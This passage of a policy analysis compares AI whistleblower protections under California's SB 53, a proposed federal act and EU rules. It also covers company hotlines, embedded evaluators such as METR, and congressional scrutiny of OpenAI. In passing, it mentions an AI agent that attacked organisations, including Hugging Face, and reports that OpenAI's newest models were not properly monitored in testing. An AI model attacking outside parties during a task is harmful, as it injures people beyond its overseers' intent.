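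Evaluators have even less protection than she does. Lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower provisions, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. If an evaluator working inside a company reported a danger to the state and the company ended the evaluator's access, the evaluator would have no claim under the act. This gap could matter more as auditing spreads. The Straits Times reported in *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* that California passed a law on independent AI auditors in September 2026.

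### The proposed federal law and the European rules

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal law has used this standard for decades and that courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe.

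The bill would also make it more expensive to dismiss a whistleblower. An employee who won her case could get her job back, along with back pay, damages and legal fees, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), a column by two lawyers at a firm that represents whistleblowers. The bill would override conflicting confidentiality, non-disparagement and arbitration agreements. Legisletter's *S. 1792* adds that the back pay would be doubled.

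Doubling back pay would help AI staff less than it might seem, because much of their pay is in shares. For example, a hypothetical researcher who earns a salary of $400,000 a year might lose $10 million in unvested shares when her employer dismisses her. Two years of salary, doubled, would give her $1.6 million. The bill's protection would depend mostly on whether a court also made the company restore her shares.

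| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | Proposed federal act | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees | Employees whose work involves critical safety risks | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors, with cover for relatives |
| What they can report | Breaches of the law | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Substantial and specific dangers, security lapses and breaches of federal law | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
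| Whom they can tell outside the company | Government agencies | The Attorney General or a federal authority | Federal officials, including Congress | Authorities, and the public in some cases |
| Whether an outside evaluator counts | No | No | Probably not | Not normally |

The federal bill probably would not have protected the messages to the evaluator either. Bullock and Arnold (2025) favour the bill in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, but say it would not cover disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, and probably would not cover reports of highly speculative future harms. METR is a private nonprofit, so a court would probably treat it like a watchdog group.

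Congress has not passed the bill. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026, and Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September. The original was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

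Another federal law could displace California's rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft in June 2026 that combined whistleblower protections with a three-year override of state laws on AI development, as Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* reported. They later split it into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". This change would probably have displaced SB 53's safety rules and might have displaced its whistleblower section too. Section 1102.5 would have been less likely to be displaced because it is a general employment law. It also covers breaches of federal law, so it could have protected staff who reported violations of the new federal rules.

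Trahan has since been rewriting the frontier safety part, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would displace only state AI laws that are less strict. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Under the new version, SB 53's whistleblower rules should survive unless the final federal rules are stricter. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Crowell & Moring (2026) expects in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* that divided government will leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

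The EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can also protect people who go public, such as when the authorities fail to act on a report in time or the danger is imminent. The directive covers only breaches, not dangers in general, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger may itself be a breach. LawAI points out that the directive protects family members and SB 53 does not, a gap that could deter Bay Area staff from speaking up, since couples there often both work in AI. But member states apply the directive through their own laws, so it will help a researcher in Dublin much more than one in San Francisco.

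### What OpenAI and Anthropic have put in place

OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline in 2024 and published its policy on raising concerns. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and said that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns. SB 53 has since made an anonymous channel a legal requirement for large developers, so they can no longer choose to close theirs.

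Both companies withdrew their non-disparagement terms, which made it easier for staff to leave and criticise them. Bullock and Arnold noted in 2025 that OpenAI's promise had not changed the law that allowed such terms, so any company could propose them again. SB 53 now forbids contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects. According to the Bloomberg Government column, this means companies cannot stop staff from speaking publicly, but the act's list of protected recipients does not include the public. A company could probably still pay departing staff to keep quiet about lawful decisions that alarm them.

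Embedded evaluators might do more for nervous staff than another hotline. An employee could raise a worry privately with someone who understands the subject and does not decide her pay, without waiting for colleagues to speak first. On 12 September, Sam Altman called "employee-like access" for evaluators "a great idea" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). OpenAI's president then signed a voluntary White House accord that included a commitment to work with an independent evaluator or auditor. The contracts with evaluators were still unfinished on 9 October.

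Anthropic has told its staff in writing to share information with METR, except in listed categories. An employee can point to this rule if a manager objects, which makes speaking safer even though the law does not cover these disclosures. It would be safer still if the company also promised never to ask evaluators which employees had talked to them.

Koch and his co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so, an account that OpenAI disputes. Their stronger argument is that voluntary oversight lets a company share what it likes and hide the rest. They note that OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. An evaluator who can talk freely to staff would make such a delay harder, but has a reason not to press too hard if access depends on the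 company's goodwill.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most capable models to submit to outside review, which would give evaluators more independence. OpenAI supports the requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Congress could also protect staff by adding the reviewers to the list of people to whom staff may report a danger.

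### The case for strict secrecy

A company cannot take back a secret once it has spread. If an employee describes a new model design to an outsider, a competitor may eventually be able to build it, which would cost the company money and could speed up the AI race that worries safety staff. Some test results are dangerous to disclose, such as the instructions that got a model to help with a biological weapon. Incident logs can contain private information about organisations that an AI agent attacked.

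Evaluators also pose risks because they may work with several competing companies, and their staff may later join one of those companies or campaign against the one they examined. A well-meaning employee who decides alone which outsiders to trust could misjudge someone's discretion. Debevoise adds that whistleblowers may have valid concerns but lack the broader context for a company's decisions. Bullock and Arnold accept that an overly broad law could let disgruntled staff pass important technical secrets to competitors.

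These are good reasons to protect model designs, the models themselves and instructions for misuse, but much weaker reasons to stop an employee from telling an evaluator that the company skipped a test or shortened a safety review. An evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement also poses much less risk than a journalist. A company worried about secrets can list what staff must not share and let them discuss everything else, as Anthropic has tried to do. But if the list is too long, staff will be no better off than under a vague rule.

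### The letter from House Democrats

On 29 October 2026, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman asking OpenAI to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. Constantin reported that they also asked what the three dismissed researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They asked, too, whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, and the Democrats requested answers by 13 November.

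Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. If this is accurate, speaking up internally was possible but did not work. SB 53 could have protected the two employees from punishment if they met its conditions, but it could not have made the executives act on the warning.

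OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. Members of the minority party can send letters but generally cannot force a company to answer. But in January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. They could ask for comparable cases from OpenAI's personnel files, which no journalist has been able to obtain.

### Evidence that protection or rewards work

The evidence for rewards is better than the evidence for protection alone. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers, and many of these cases involve health care. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied corporate fraud and found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. Rewards are a plausible explanation, although fraud in health care may also be easier for employees to notice. They found no rise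 in the share of frauds that employees exposed after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened employees' protection in 2002, but their data ended only two years later, which may have been too soon to see an effect.

Bullock and Arnold report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, had also awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of about $5 million each. Debevoise says the SEC awarded only $60 million in the 2025 financial year, a steep fall that may partly be due to closer scrutiny of claims.

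Neither SB 53 nor the proposed federal act offers whistleblowers rewards, and copying the SEC's scheme would be difficult. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects from wrongdoers. A company that takes a lawful but dangerous risk pays no fine, so there would be nothing to share. Even a $5 million reward might not tempt an employee who would lose much more in unvested shares. It could matter more to a recent recruit or a contractor with no equity.

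Nobody appears to have measured whether SB 53 has changed how many safety staff speak up, lose their jobs or resign. From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymous yearly totals based on reports from covered employees. A low total could mean that staff had little to report, preferred the internal channel, or did not trust the law to protect them.
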